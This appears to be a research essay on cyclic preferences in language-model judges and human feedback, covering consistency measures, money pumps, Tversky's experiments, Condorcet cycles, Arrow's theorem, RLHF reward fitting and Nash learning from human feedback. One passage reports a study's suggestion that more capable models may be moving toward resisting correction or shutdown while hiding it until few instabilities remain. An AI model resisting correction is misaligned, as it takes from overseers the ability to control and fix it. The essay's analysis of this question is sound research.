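Adding responses to a graph never removes an existing cycle, so it can only raise the share of prompts with a cycle or leave it unchanged. The share usually rises quickly because the number of triples grows roughly with the cube of the number of responses. If each triple independently had a 1% chance of being cyclic, about 10% of prompts with five responses would have a cyclic triple, as would 43% of prompts with eight and almost all prompts with twenty.

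Gupta and Kumar took 30 documents with eight machine-written summaries each and had four models compare every pair of summaries for each document. The models judged coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance separately. Depending on the model and the criterion, only 0.8% to 4.1% of the triples of summaries were cyclic, but 33% to 67% of the documents had at least one cycle.

Gupta and Kumar conclude that inconsistency is widespread despite the low average rates of cyclic triples. But much of the gap between those rates and the share of documents with at least one cycle arises because each document has 56 triples. For coherence, 0.8% of Llama-3.1-70B's triples were cyclic. If these had been spread independently over the documents, about 36% of documents would have had at least one, compared with the actual 33%.

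The results for Mistral-Small are better evidence that some documents are much worse than others, which an overall average would not reveal. For coherence, 4.1% of its triples were cyclic. If the triples were independent, about 90% of documents would have at least one cyclic triple, but only 50% did, so the cycles were concentrated in fewer documents. The worst document had 17 cyclic triples out of 56 (30.4%), which is about a quarter of the model's total for coherence and more than the 14 that coin flips would give on average.

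Studies that use different numbers of responses should therefore not compare the share of prompts that have a cycle. The share of triples that are cyclic is a fairer basis for comparison. Pokharel and colleagues show how the coefficient of consistency depends on this share, which they call r. For an odd number of responses,

ζ = 1 − 4r(n − 2)/(n + 1),

and the formula for even numbers is similar. As n grows, the coefficient approaches 1 − 4r. If 5% of triples are cyclic, for example, it is 0.9 for five responses and falls towards 0.8 for larger sets.

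The share of cyclic triples may change as the set grows, depending on which items the experimenter adds. Pokharel and colleagues studied a Bradley–Terry model with equally spaced rewards, so each new item extends the range of rewards. The share then falls roughly as the inverse square of the number of items, because most triples contain items whose rewards are far apart. A judge that follows the model almost never prefers the lower-reward item in those comparisons.

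In their data from language models, the share of cyclic triples stayed about the same as the sets grew. They infer that the models' inconsistencies do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. But they drew the smaller sets at random from the full set, and a random subset has, on average, the same share as the whole, so the share would have stayed about the same for any judge, including one that followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

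### Consistency within a run and stability between runs

A judge can avoid cycles and still be unreliable. Pokharel and colleagues describe a method that shuffles the items at random and then answers every comparison according to the shuffled order. Each run is free of cycles, but the rankings from different runs are unrelated. A method at the other extreme returns the same ranking and the same cyclic triples in every run, so it is perfectly stable but can have a low coefficient of consistency.

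They tested both properties with three small open models: Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an eight-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The models compared people rather than responses to a prompt, deciding which of two households seeking homeless services was more vulnerable, or which of two emergency patients a doctor should see first. There were 325 single adults, 698 families, 561 young people and 500 patients.

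Comparing every pair would have been expensive, so each run used a random 40% of the pairs. The probability that all three pairs in a triple were compared was 0.4³, or 6.4%, which left about 360,000 complete triples for the single adults. Because the pairs were chosen at random, the share of cyclic triples among these is an unbiased estimate of the share among all triples. The same estimate might be biased for BlitzRank, which chooses its comparisons based on earlier results.

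They measured stability by turning each run's verdicts into a ranking and comparing the rankings from two runs with Kendall's τ. τ is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Items | Llama: ζ | DeepSeek: ζ | Qwen: ζ | Llama: τ | DeepSeek: τ | Qwen: τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
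| Families | 0.867 | 0.815 | 0.793 | 0.880 | 0.885 | 0.930 |
| Young people | 0.917 | 0.851 | 0.839 | 0.923 | 0.887 | 0.925 |
| Emergency patients | 0.900 | 0.839 | 0.819 | 0.895 | 0.896 | 0.897 |

Llama had the highest coefficient of consistency for all four groups. Qwen had the lowest for every group except the single adults, for whom DeepSeek had the lowest. Qwen ranked first on stability for all four groups. Pokharel and colleagues conclude that choosing a model by only one of the two measures can be misleading.

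Llama's lead in consistency is better supported than Qwen's lead in stability. For the emergency patients, the three values of τ differ by less than 0.003, and for the young people, Qwen is only about 0.001 ahead of Llama. Qwen's lead is clear for the families, where its two rankings agreed on 96.5% of pairs and Llama's agreed on 94%.

The two runs also used different random samples of pairs, so they could produce different rankings even if the model's verdict on each pair never changed. Pokharel and colleagues show this in a simulation with 30 items and fixed verdicts. τ averaged about 0.55 when each run used only 20% of the pairs and rose to 1 when both runs used all the pairs, while the estimated coefficient of consistency stayed at about 0.86 throughout.

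They therefore advise anyone who finds high consistency but low stability to collect more comparisons. This would not help with their example of a judge that shuffles the items before each run, because its rankings would still be unrelated even if it compared every pair. Asking about the same pairs in both runs would distinguish this judge from one with fixed verdicts, since the fixed judge would repeat its answers and the shuffling judge would contradict about half of them.

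## Does perfect alignment require an acyclic order?

A judge whose preferences form a cycle is inconsistent. To conclude that it is also imperfectly aligned, we need to know what it ought to prefer. Zhang and colleagues take their answer from the reward function that RLHF and DPO assume. But a training method can rest on a false assumption. Developers can fit rewards to human choices that follow no reward function, just as one can fit a straight line to points on a curve. The argument therefore needs a premise about the preferences that the model is supposed to match. In full, it has three premises:

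1. For each prompt, a single reward function describes what the model ought to prefer.
2. Whenever a perfectly aligned model prefers one response to another, the preferred response has the higher reward.
3. The model judges every pair by the same standard and in the same context, so each response has the same reward in every comparison.

If all three premises are true, the model's preferences follow one reward function, so its preference graph has no cycles. The third premise is already part of the phrase "a single reward function", but it is worth stating separately because a judge can follow a reward function in every comparison, but not always the same one.

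What the model ought to prefer could depend on one person or on many. Even for one person, the first premise is controversial.

### Money pumps

The best-known argument that a rational person's preferences contain no cycles is the money pump. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, traces it to the philosophers Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, who published it in 1955. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, illustrates it with a dean who has three contracts for a new professor. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers A to B and B to C because the extra prestige costs only $500 each time. But the professor also prefers C to A, because C pays $1,000 more.

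The professor starts with contract A and pays the dean $20 to exchange it for C, another $20 to exchange C for B, and another $20 to exchange B for A. The professor now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can offer the same trades again.

A professor who knew the dean's plan could avoid this by reasoning backwards. At the third offer, the professor would pay to exchange B for A. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave the professor with A and $60 less, which is worse than keeping C. So the professor accepts the first offer and refuses the second, having paid $20 for a contract they prefer to A.

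Gustafsson answers by changing the order of the offers. The dean first asks for $20 to let the professor keep A and hear no more offers. If the professor refuses, the dean offers to exchange A for B for free, and if the professor refuses that too, to exchange A for C for free. At the last offer, the professor would take C. The middle offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and the professor would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A with $20 less. If the professor would give up more than $20 to have A rather than B, they pay, even though they could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers. Foresight doesn't help here, because it leads the professor to pay.

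The argument assumes that anyone who prefers one option to another is willing to give up at least a little to get it. It also assumes that knowingly paying for something one could have kept for free is irrational, and that preferences that lead to this in any possible situation are irrational in every situation, even if that situation never arises. Finally, it assumes that a person chooses at each point by looking only at the options that are still open.

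Critics often reject this last assumption. A professor who decides in advance to refuse every offer, and does so, loses nothing and can still have cyclic preferences. Gustafsson argues that this defence fails when spelled out in detail. It also requires the professor to keep A at the last offer despite preferring C, and so not to act on one of the preferences in the cycle.

A judge of responses has no money to lose, but cycles can make its final choice depend on the order in which it compares the responses, which is irrelevant to their quality. Take the invented judge that prefers A to B, B to D and D to A. Suppose a developer wants the best of the three and has the judge compare two of them, then compare the winner with the third. D wins if the judge starts with A and B, A wins if it starts with B and D, and B wins if it starts with A and D.

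Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, tested whether language models would give up their cycles on reflection. They drew random sets of six cards from the game Dominion and asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to choose between every pair in each set. They then described a cycle in the model's choices and asked whether the model wanted to remove it. GPT-4 always chose to remove it, whether the question was about keeping the cycle or removing it. GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes chose to keep it. Both models are now old, and GPT-4 may only have repeated a common view from its training data. Still, its answers are consistent with the money-pump argument that cycles should be corrected.

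If the argument works, it supports the first premise under one understanding of alignment, that a model should match the preferences a person would have if fully rational. If a model should instead match people's actual preferences, the premise depends on facts about human psychology.

### Cycles in one person's choices

A sensible-looking rule can produce cycles. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, describes an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable. If two applicants' scores differ by more than 3 points, the employer picks the higher scorer. Otherwise, the employer picks the more experienced one. Suppose three applicants have scores of 116, 119 and 122, and 6, 4 and 2 years of experience. The employer prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, because each pair's scores differ by only 3 points and the preferred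 applicant has more experience. But the third scores 6 points more than the first, so the employer prefers the third to the first. A person comparing responses could form a cycle in the same way by choosing the more accurate response, or the shorter one when both are about equally accurate.

Tversky tested this idea with five gambles. The chance of winning rose in small steps from 7/24 to 11/24, while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Each gamble was on a card that showed the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as a coloured part of a disc, so small differences in probability were easy to ignore. Tversky invited 18 Harvard students to a preliminary session and kept the eight whose choices suggested cycles. Over five weeks, each student chose between every pair of gambles 20 times.

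Six of the eight students had cycles in their majority choices. One student chose the gamble with the larger prize in 75% to 85% of comparisons between neighbouring gambles, but chose the one with the better odds 85% of the time when comparing the two gambles at the ends of the range. Another student described choosing this way, going by the prize when the odds were close and by the odds when they were far apart. Asked whether this could lead to intransitive choices, the student answered, "I do not think so, but I am not sure." When Tversky explained transitivity to the participants, they were almost certain that their own preferences were transitive.

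How often people do this depends on the options. Tversky tested another 36 students, and 13 of them met the criterion from the preliminary session when choosing between the original gambles. Only 6 met it when the steps in probability were twice as large.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, doubt that these results show cyclic preferences. Their example is an academic adviser who meets a student three times a week. She picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time, so her majority choices form a cycle. But she always picks the place nearer to where she has just taught. She teaches in a different building each day, and on any one day her preferences have a strict order.

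The adviser's choices satisfy the first premise each day but violate the third, because her standard changes between comparisons. A drawing of her majority choices would therefore show a cycle even though none of her choices was a mistake.

This explanation is testable because shifting between strict orders can produce only some choice probabilities. Anyone whose strict order puts C above A must also prefer B to A or C to B, since otherwise the order would be A, B, C. The probability of choosing C over A therefore can't exceed the probability of choosing B over A plus that of choosing C over B. The adviser is exactly at this limit, since 2/3 equals 1/3 plus 1/3. A second adviser chooses A over B and B over C 90% of the time each, and A over C 70% of the time. This adviser's majority choices have no cycle, but no mixture of strict orders could produce these percentages. Under any such mixture,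 the adviser would choose C over A at most 20% of the time (10% plus 10%), but the actual figure is 30%.

When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's eight participants, six exceeded the limit, but only one by more than chance could easily explain. They then repeated the experiment with 18 students not selected for cycles, adding a second set of cash gambles and a set with prizes such as coffees and film rentals. Only one student violated the limit significantly, and did so in both sets of cash gambles.

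They also criticise Tversky's use of forced choice. A person who has no preference between two gambles must still pick one, and may pick each about half the time. Small random differences can then create a majority cycle even though the person has no preference among the gambles. The same problem arises for language models when the experimenter does not let them declare a tie.

Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, reanalysed Tversky's experiment and four replications. They review other researchers' Bayesian analyses, which found strong evidence against shifting strict orders for three of Tversky's eight participants and for about a quarter of participants across the replications. They also compared Tversky's threshold rule with a model in which people weigh the difference in odds against the difference in prizes. A form of this second model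 that allows cycles fitted about a fifth of all participants significantly better. For most of the people whose choices strongly supported it, there was also strong evidence against transitive preferences.

A minority of people therefore probably have cyclic preferences, at least between gambles chosen to bring them out. If perfect alignment means matching a person on every pair, a model perfectly aligned with someone who truly prefers A to B, B to D and D to A must have the same cycle. But the students were confident that their preferences were transitive, which suggests that they would have rejected the cycle if they had noticed it. Developers who want a model to follow a person's considered preferences would then have a reason not to copy the cycle.

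### Could "better than" itself be cyclic?

Some philosophers think that even careful, well-informed preferences can be cyclic. Warren Quinn's example is the "self-torturer", who wears a device that delivers electric current at settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week, he may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he may never move back down. Neighbouring settings feel the same, so taking the money always seems worthwhile. But the highest settings are agonising, and he would give back all the money to return to 0. His preferences form a cycle because he prefers each setting to the one below it but also prefers 0 to 1,000.

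Responses to a prompt could have the same structure. Suppose a model writes fifty versions of some medical advice, each with one more warning than the last. Each added warning makes the advice slightly safer, and a reader would not notice the extra length. But the last version has so many warnings that nobody can use it, and the first is clearly better.

Quinn proposed that the self-torturer choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though one more step will look better when he gets there. This prevents the disaster but, like the professor's decision to refuse every offer, leaves the cycle of preferences in place.

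Another reply is that neighbouring settings do differ, even if nobody can feel the difference directly. Gustafsson makes a similar point about coffee. Someone may be unable to taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but able to taste the difference between one and three. They can then tell one lump from two indirectly, because one tastes different from three and two does not. If the small differences are real, the self-torturer should count them. At some setting, the extra pain would no longer be worth $10,000, and preferring the next setting would be a mistake.

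Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels make the more radical claim that "better than" is not transitive. Their examples use differences large enough to notice. In one, a long series of ordeals begins with a year of torture. Each ordeal hurts somewhat less than the one before but lasts several times as long, and it seems worse overall. In the last ordeal, the pain is only a mild ache, spread over an immensely long life. Many people would choose that life over the year of torture. If all these judgments are correct, each ordeal is better than the next, but the last is better than the first.

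Temkin's explanation is that different considerations matter in different comparisons. Duration matters a great deal when we compare two similar pains, but perhaps very little when we compare torture with a mild ache. On this view, how good an option is depends on what it is compared with. No reward function could then describe what a model ought to prefer, and the first premise would be false even for a perfectly rational person.

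One reply, which John Broome has defended, is that transitivity is part of the meaning of "better than", as it is of "taller than". Others keep transitivity by rejecting one of the judgments. Perhaps the ache really is worse once it lasts long enough, and people misjudge it because they cannot imagine such lengths of time. Or perhaps at some point in the series, a milder pain is no longer worse however long it lasts. Each of these replies has an unattractive consequence, which is why the examples remain a puzzle. The examples are unlike most comparisons between model responses, but a choice between a slightly safer response and a much longer one could raise the same issue.

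An option's value can also depend on the alternatives in a more ordinary way. Gustafsson discusses a person who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home because refusing to go mountaineering would be cowardly. One way to remove the cycle is to treat staying at home as two different options, depending on whether the alternative is visiting Rome or mountaineering.

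Gustafsson warns that this method could explain away any cycle unless it is restricted. He therefore treats two outcomes as different only if a rational person may care about the difference. Cowardice passes this test, but when a judge compares responses, a change in the second response alone usually would not. For example, a judge may notice an error in response A only when it sees B, which gets the same fact right, and so rate A lower against B than against D. A perfect judge would notice the error in both comparisons, because A contains it each time.

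### Responses that are equal or incomparable

Even if a person's preferences have no cycles, they may not form a strict order. Some responses may be equal in value. Others may be incomparable, which means that neither is better and they are not equal. Suppose one response to a request for feedback is frank and another is kind, and a person cannot say which is better. Correcting a small spelling mistake then improves the frank response. If the two had been equal, the corrected version would now be better than the kind one. If the person still cannot choose, the two were incomparable.

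A judge forced to choose between incomparable responses can produce a cycle without making a mistake. Suppose it compares a frank response, a corrected version of that response, and a kind response that is incomparable to both. It correctly prefers the corrected version to the original, then picks the original over the kind response and the kind response over the corrected version. These verdicts form a cycle, but the last two were arbitrary choices between incomparable responses, so neither was wrong. Forced choices among three equally good responses can also form a cycle, and in that case none of the verdicts can be wrong.

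Gustafsson argues that rational preferences leave no options incomparable, but the money-pump argument is weaker here. Someone who cannot compare A and B may exchange A for B, and then B for a slightly worse version of A, ending up worse off than at the start. But nothing forces the second exchange, so the person may also stop at B and lose nothing. To reach his conclusion, Gustafsson needs the further principle that a series of choices is irrational only if at least one of the choices, or the person's preferences or beliefs, is irrational.

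A model can be acyclic even if some responses are incomparable. Under the definition that Liu and colleagues use, a reward function can give such responses any rewards that respect the other preferences, and a model that follows that function has no cycles. But if people have no preference within the incomparable pairs, a model that chooses differently on them is no less aligned, even if its choices form a cycle. Acyclicity is a requirement only if one assumes a strict order or lets the model decline to choose.

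### Writing well and judging well

The second premise is about verdicts, but people usually call a model aligned because of what it writes or does. A model could write an excellent response to every prompt and still be poor at choosing between two mediocre responses that it would never write. Its inconsistent verdicts might never affect anyone if people use it only as an assistant, but they matter a great deal if developers use it to judge responses for training another model.

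The argument therefore works only if "perfectly aligned" covers a model's verdicts. This is a reasonable use of the term, since a person who asks which of two responses is better wants a correct answer. But it also means that a perfectly aligned model never makes a mistake in judging. A model that cannot follow difficult proofs may rank three of them in a cycle even if it judges them only on correctness. Most people would call this a lack of ability rather than a failure of alignment.

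Zhang and colleagues connect the two abilities by assuming that a model's verdicts come from the latent reward function that DPO attributes to it. But such a reward never produces a cycle, even in a badly trained model. If verdicts always followed it, even a harmful model would have an acyclic graph, and the absence of cycles could not distinguish aligned models from misaligned ones. The cycles in the experiments imply that verdicts do not always follow the reward, so its existence is no reason to expect acyclic verdicts.

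A weaker version of the assumption may still be true. Verdicts could be a noisy measure of the implicit reward, accurate when two responses have very different rewards and unreliable when the rewards are close. Researchers could test this with any model whose trained and reference versions are both available. They would compute the implicit reward of each response in a preference graph from the two models' probabilities, then check how often the verdict favours the response with the higher reward. If the weaker assumption holds, most verdicts should favour that response, and the exceptions should mainly be between responses with close rewards.

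A second test would change the implicit reward and check whether the model's verdicts change too. An experimenter could use DPO to make a model more likely to write polite responses, with no training prompts that ask which response is better. If the model then also started choosing the polite response in new comparisons, writing and judging would seem to share a standard. The DPO objective doesn't guarantee this, because it uses the probability of each response given the prompt, and the model never has to choose between two responses shown together.

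A model's likelihoods are known to differ from its judgments. This is a reason for doubt, but not a conclusive one, because the implicit reward is not a likelihood.

### Acyclic judges that are wrong

If all three premises are true, they show that a perfectly aligned model has no cycles, but not that a model without cycles is aligned. A judge that always prefers the longer response has no cycles, because each response has a single length. A judge that exactly reverses the right order also has no cycles, even though all its verdicts are wrong.

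An acyclic judge can therefore be much less accurate than a cyclic one. Suppose the right order of the five invented responses is A, B, C, D, E. The judge from the earlier example gets nine of the ten pairs right, and its only mistake, preferring D to A, creates all its cycles. A second judge always prefers the longer response, and the responses from longest to shortest are C, E, A, D, B. This judge gets only four pairs right, but its coefficient of consistency is 1, the maximum, compared with 0.6 for the more accurate judge.

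Consistent preferences could even make a misaligned model harder to correct. Lucassen and colleagues found far fewer cycles in GPT-4's choices than in GPT-3.5-turbo's, and they offer two interpretations. More capable models may be approaching stable preferences that still allow people to correct them or shut them down. Or they may be on the way to resisting correction, which would become visible only once few instabilities remain. Both interpretations are compatible with a decline in cycles, so an experiment with cards cannot show which is right.

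A more limited claim survives the objections. If the right answer for a set of responses is a strict order, a cycle among them proves that at least one verdict is wrong, even if we don't know what the order is. The table compares the cycle of A, B and D with each of the six possible orders.

| Right order | A over B (0.82) | B over D (0.65) | D over A (0.55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, D | Right | Right | Wrong |
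| B, D, A | Wrong | Right | Right |
| D, A, B | Right | Wrong | Right |
| A, D, B | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| B, A, D | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| D, B, A | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

Every order makes one or two of the verdicts wrong, and each verdict is wrong under three of the six orders. The cycle alone therefore gives no reason to suspect one verdict more than another. ContraSolver assumes that verdicts with higher probabilities are more reliable, which would make D over A the most likely mistake, but the cycle is no evidence for that assumption.

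For larger sets, the smallest number of arrows one must reverse to get a strict order is also the smallest number of verdicts that can be wrong. The five invented responses need one reversal, so the judge can be right about at most nine of the ten pairs. It must also be right about at least one, because if it were wrong about every pair, its verdicts would form the reverse of the right order, which has no cycles.

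## When the human preferences to be matched are cyclic

A cycle in a judge's verdicts is proof of an error only if the correct preferences form a strict order. A group's preferences may not form a strict order even if each member's do. Developers usually train a model on choices made by many people, so the preferences they want it to match may contain a cycle.

### Three groups and three majorities

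The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785. Suppose people compare three responses, X, Y and Z, and fall into three groups of equal size, each with its own ranking.

| Share of people | Ranking | X or Y? | Y or Z? | Z or X? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | X, Y, Z | X | Y | X |
| One third | Y, Z, X | Y | Y | Z |
| One third | Z, X, Y | X | Z | Z |
| Majority | | X (two thirds) | Y (two thirds) | Z (two thirds) |

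The majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. This is a Condorcet cycle, and it arises even though no individual's preferences are cyclic. The academic adviser's choices of meeting place showed the same pattern because the adviser ranked the places differently each day, just as different groups of people rank the options differently here.

A model that sided with the majority on every pair would also have this cycle, and it would agree with a randomly chosen person in two thirds of comparisons. A model that ranked the responses X, Y, Z would agree in five ninths (56%), because it sides with the minority on Z and X, and no other strict order does better. If perfect alignment means siding with the majority on every pair, a perfectly aligned model must have a cycle here, so ContraSolver's claim is false.

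The limit that the adviser's choices reached also applies to groups, so the three majority shares in a cycle cannot add up to more than 2. In Condorcet's example they add up to exactly 2. For the invented judge that prefers A to B (0.82), B to D (0.65) and D to A (0.55), the total is 2.02. No group of people with strict orders could produce those three shares, so at least one of them would be wrong as an estimate of how many people hold that preference.

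### How likely a cycle is

If three people each pick one of the six possible rankings at random, there are 216 possible outcomes. A cycle appears only if they hold the three rankings in the table, one each, or the reverse of those three, one each. This happens in 12 outcomes, or 5.6%. Liu and colleagues found a similar figure for whole populations. When they treated every possible division of people among the six rankings as equally likely, about 6% of the divisions produced a cycle.

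The chance grows with the number of responses. In the same paper, which the *Annals of Statistics* has accepted, they proved that if at least three people each rank n responses at random,

P(cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁ exp(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The chance of avoiding a cycle therefore shrinks exponentially as n grows.

When three people rank responses at random, any given set of three responses has a 5.6% chance of forming a cycle. If the responses are divided into separate sets of three, each set has this chance independently, because the order within one set doesn't depend on the order within the others. Thirty responses make ten sets, which gives at least a 43% chance of a cycle somewhere, and 300 responses give at least 99.7%. The true chances are higher, because this calculation ignores triples that draw on more than one set.

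People do not rank responses at random, so Liu and colleagues also proved the result for the Luce model. In this model, each response has a positive weight, and each person builds a ranking from the top down, picking each next response from those left with probability proportional to its weight. The weights must lie between two fixed positive limits, and the constants c₁ and c₂ now depend on those limits and on the number of people.

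Cycles can be much less likely when responses differ clearly in quality. Suppose three responses have weights of 100, 10 and 1, so that a person prefers the first to the second with a probability of 91%. The chance that three people produce a cycle then falls from 5.6% to about one in 14,000. With such differences, a cycle may become likely only in a very large set of responses.

The theorem also keeps the number of people fixed while the number of responses grows. In the Luce model, a person prefers response i to response j with probability λᵢ / (λᵢ + λⱼ), where λ is a response's weight. This is the Bradley–Terry model with the logarithm of the weight as the reward. If the weights differ, the majorities in a very large population follow them and so form no cycle. The cycles in the theorem come from small panels, whose majorities can differ from the population's by chance. If all the weights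 are equal, the population splits evenly on every pair, and a panel's majorities are due entirely to chance. Matching a cycle that arose by chance would not bring a model closer to what people in general prefer.

The cycle produced by Condorcet's three groups is more serious, because asking more people would not remove it. The theorems cannot show whether people who compare model responses are divided in this way. Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Kurrild-Klitgaard as an example of cyclic preferences in real data. Measuring how often such cycles occur for model responses would require many people to compare every pair in the same set of responses.

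### Disagreement without cycles, and cycles without a crowd

People can disagree strongly without their majority preferences forming a cycle. Suppose they disagree only about how long a response should be, and each person likes a response less the further it is from their ideal length. Economists call such preferences single-peaked, and Duncan Black proved in 1948 that the majority preferences of an odd number of such people contain no cycle. Among any three responses, the one of middle length is nobody's last choice. In Condorcet's example, every response is the last choice of one group, so no ordering of the responses along a line makes all three rankings single-peaked. A cycle requires a more complicated disagreement, such as one about both length and accuracy.

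A cycle can also arise when several criteria, rather than several people, rank the options. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) treats the metrics of a benchmark as voters. It uses published results for language models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice tests in 57 subjects. On formal logic, the ranking by accuracy is GPT-4, Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5. The ranking by speed is Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and the ranking by shortness of output is GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Qwen1.5. These are Condorcet's three rankings again, so GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4, each on two of the three metrics.

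Such cycles appeared in 51 of the 57 subjects. The search ran over combinations of metrics, so this result shows only that in nearly every subject, at least one combination produces a cycle. In a systematic test of 83 sets of models and 42 sets of metrics, the majority preferences were transitive in 93.65% of cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings.

Most of the cycles came from metrics that measure different things. The majority preferences were transitive in all cases with three measures of accuracy, in 99.94% with two measures of accuracy and one of efficiency, and in only 80.84% with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. Cycles may be more common elsewhere, since only 40 of 80 datasets from OpenML, a machine-learning collection, gave a consistent majority ranking.

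These experiments rank models, not responses. But a person or a judge told to choose the response that is better on most of several criteria would follow the same rule, and could produce a cycle without misjudging any criterion.

### What a single reward leaves out

Alignment need not mean matching the majority preference on every pair. The usual form of RLHF pools everyone's choices and fits one reward function to them with the Bradley–Terry model. The resulting ranking has no cycles and, if all pairs count equally, orders the responses by their total wins, as in the example of the three players.

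Let pᵢⱼ be the share of people who prefer response i to response j, and suppose every pair appears equally often in the data. The fit chooses the rewards that maximise

Σ pᵢⱼ log σ(rᵢ − rⱼ),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs and σ is the logistic function. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each reward is zero, which gives

Σⱼ pᵢⱼ = Σⱼ σ(rᵢ − rⱼ).

The left side is response i's actual number of wins, and the right side is the number the fitted model predicts. A response with a higher reward has a better predicted chance against every opponent, so the rewards rank the responses by their total wins. This is the same as the ranking given by the Borda count, a voting method in which each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. The two rankings can differ if some pairs appear more often than others.

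In Condorcet's example, each response's win rates against the other two add up to 2/3 + 1/3 = 1. The fit therefore gives all three the same reward and predicts an even split on every pair. It would do the same if everyone had chosen by tossing a coin, so the fitted reward cannot distinguish three groups with firm, conflicting rankings from a population with no preferences.

A slight imbalance between the groups breaks the tie. Suppose their shares are 35%, 33% and 32%, in the order of the table. The totals are then 1.02 for X, 1.01 for Y and 0.97 for Z. X gets the highest reward and Z the lowest, although 65% of people prefer Z to X. The effect on the trained model depends on β, the strength of the penalty for drifting. The rewards of X and Z differ by about 0.07, so with β = 0.1, training about doubles the probability of X relative to Z. With β = 0.01, training multiplies that ratio by nearly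 800.

As with the three players, the fitted rewards can contradict a majority preference even when there is no cycle. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two people rank the responses X, Y, Z and three rank them Z, X, Y. Z beats each of the others by three votes to two. But X gets 7 Borda points, Z gets 6 and Y gets 2, so X has the highest reward. The fitted model predicts that 58% of people would prefer X to Z, but only 40% do.

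This is not obviously a fault. All five people put X first or second, while two put Z last, so a developer who wants to avoid responses that some people dislike might well choose X. A clearer weakness is that the result depends on Y, which everybody ranks below X. If we remove Y, Z beats X by three votes to two. Gordienko and colleagues found reversals of this kind in 44 of the 57 MMLU subjects when they ranked models by average rank and then added another model. In RLHF, the order of two rewards can likewise depend on which other responses are in the training data.

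Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every method of combining rankings has some such drawback. With three or more options and at least two voters, no method can meet all of these conditions:

- It accepts any combination of individual rankings.
- It always returns a consistent ranking, possibly with ties.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- No single voter always decides the result.
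- The group's order of two options depends only on how the voters rank those two.

The Borda count breaks the last condition, and majority voting on each pair breaks the requirement of a consistent ranking. So a single reward function can describe what a model ought to prefer on behalf of a group only after someone has chosen how to combine people's preferences, and the people's rankings do not determine that choice. A developer could avoid the choice by matching each person separately. Each group in Condorcet's example would then get a model with its own strict order.

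### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a training method that does not need a reward function. It starts with a preference model, which predicts how likely people are to prefer one response to another. Two language models then play a game in which each writes a response, and each tries to make its own response the preferred one. The aim is to find the language model π that does best against its strongest opponent π′:

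max over π, min over π′, of P(π beats π′).

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing its strategy alone.

In Condorcet's example, a model that always wrote X would lose two thirds of its comparisons to one that always wrote Z. A model that wrote X, Y and Z a third of the time each would win half of its comparisons against any opponent, so this mixture is the equilibrium. In any three-way cycle, the equilibrium share of each response is proportional to how far the majority between the other two exceeds one half. With groups of 35%, 33% and 32%, the equilibrium model writes X 36% of the time, Y 30% and Z 34%. A model trained on the same groups using RLHF, without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, would write only X.

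The preference model used for judging still contains the cycle. The trained language model is the best possible response to cyclic human preferences, but its likelihoods, like those of any language model, contain no cycle.

Some cycles do not affect the solution. Liu and colleagues describe four responses, three of which form a cycle with majorities of 51%, 51% and 54%. The fourth beats each of them with majorities of 51% to 53%, so the equilibrium is always to write the fourth. They prove that, if there are no ties, the equilibrium is a single response exactly when one response beats all the others.

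When no response beats all the others, the equilibrium uses only responses from the top tied group, the strongly connected component whose members beat everything outside it, but it may not use all of them. Suppose we add to Condorcet's example a response W that beats X but loses to Y and Z, each time with a majority of two thirds. W belongs to the top group because W beats X, X beats Y, and Y beats W. But the even mixture of X, Y and Z beats W five ninths of the time, so the equilibrium never includes W.

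Liu and colleagues see this as a way to preserve minority preferences. They proved that in the Luce model with bounded weights, the chance that one response beats all the others approaches zero as the number of responses grows. With three people, it falls roughly as one over the square root of that number, so quadrupling the responses halves it. This result, too, is about small panels. The equilibrium also protects minorities only when no response beats all the others. If 51% of people prefer one response to every alternative, the equilibrium is to write that response every time, whatever the other 49% want. These results also assume that the penalty for drifting is close to zero, whereas developers keep one in practice.

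Finding the equilibrium takes repeated rounds of training. In self-play preference optimisation (SPPO), which Huang and colleagues use and extend, the language model writes several responses to each prompt. The preference model estimates each response's average chance of beating the language model's own responses, and training makes the responses with high averages more likely.

Each round thus works like a Borda count among the model's own responses, but the competing responses change as the model does. If the model mostly writes X, training favours Z. Once Z is common, training favours Y, and then X again. Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee for the average of the models from all the rounds of their own version, but their experiments test the models from individual rounds.

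### Preference models that can represent cycles

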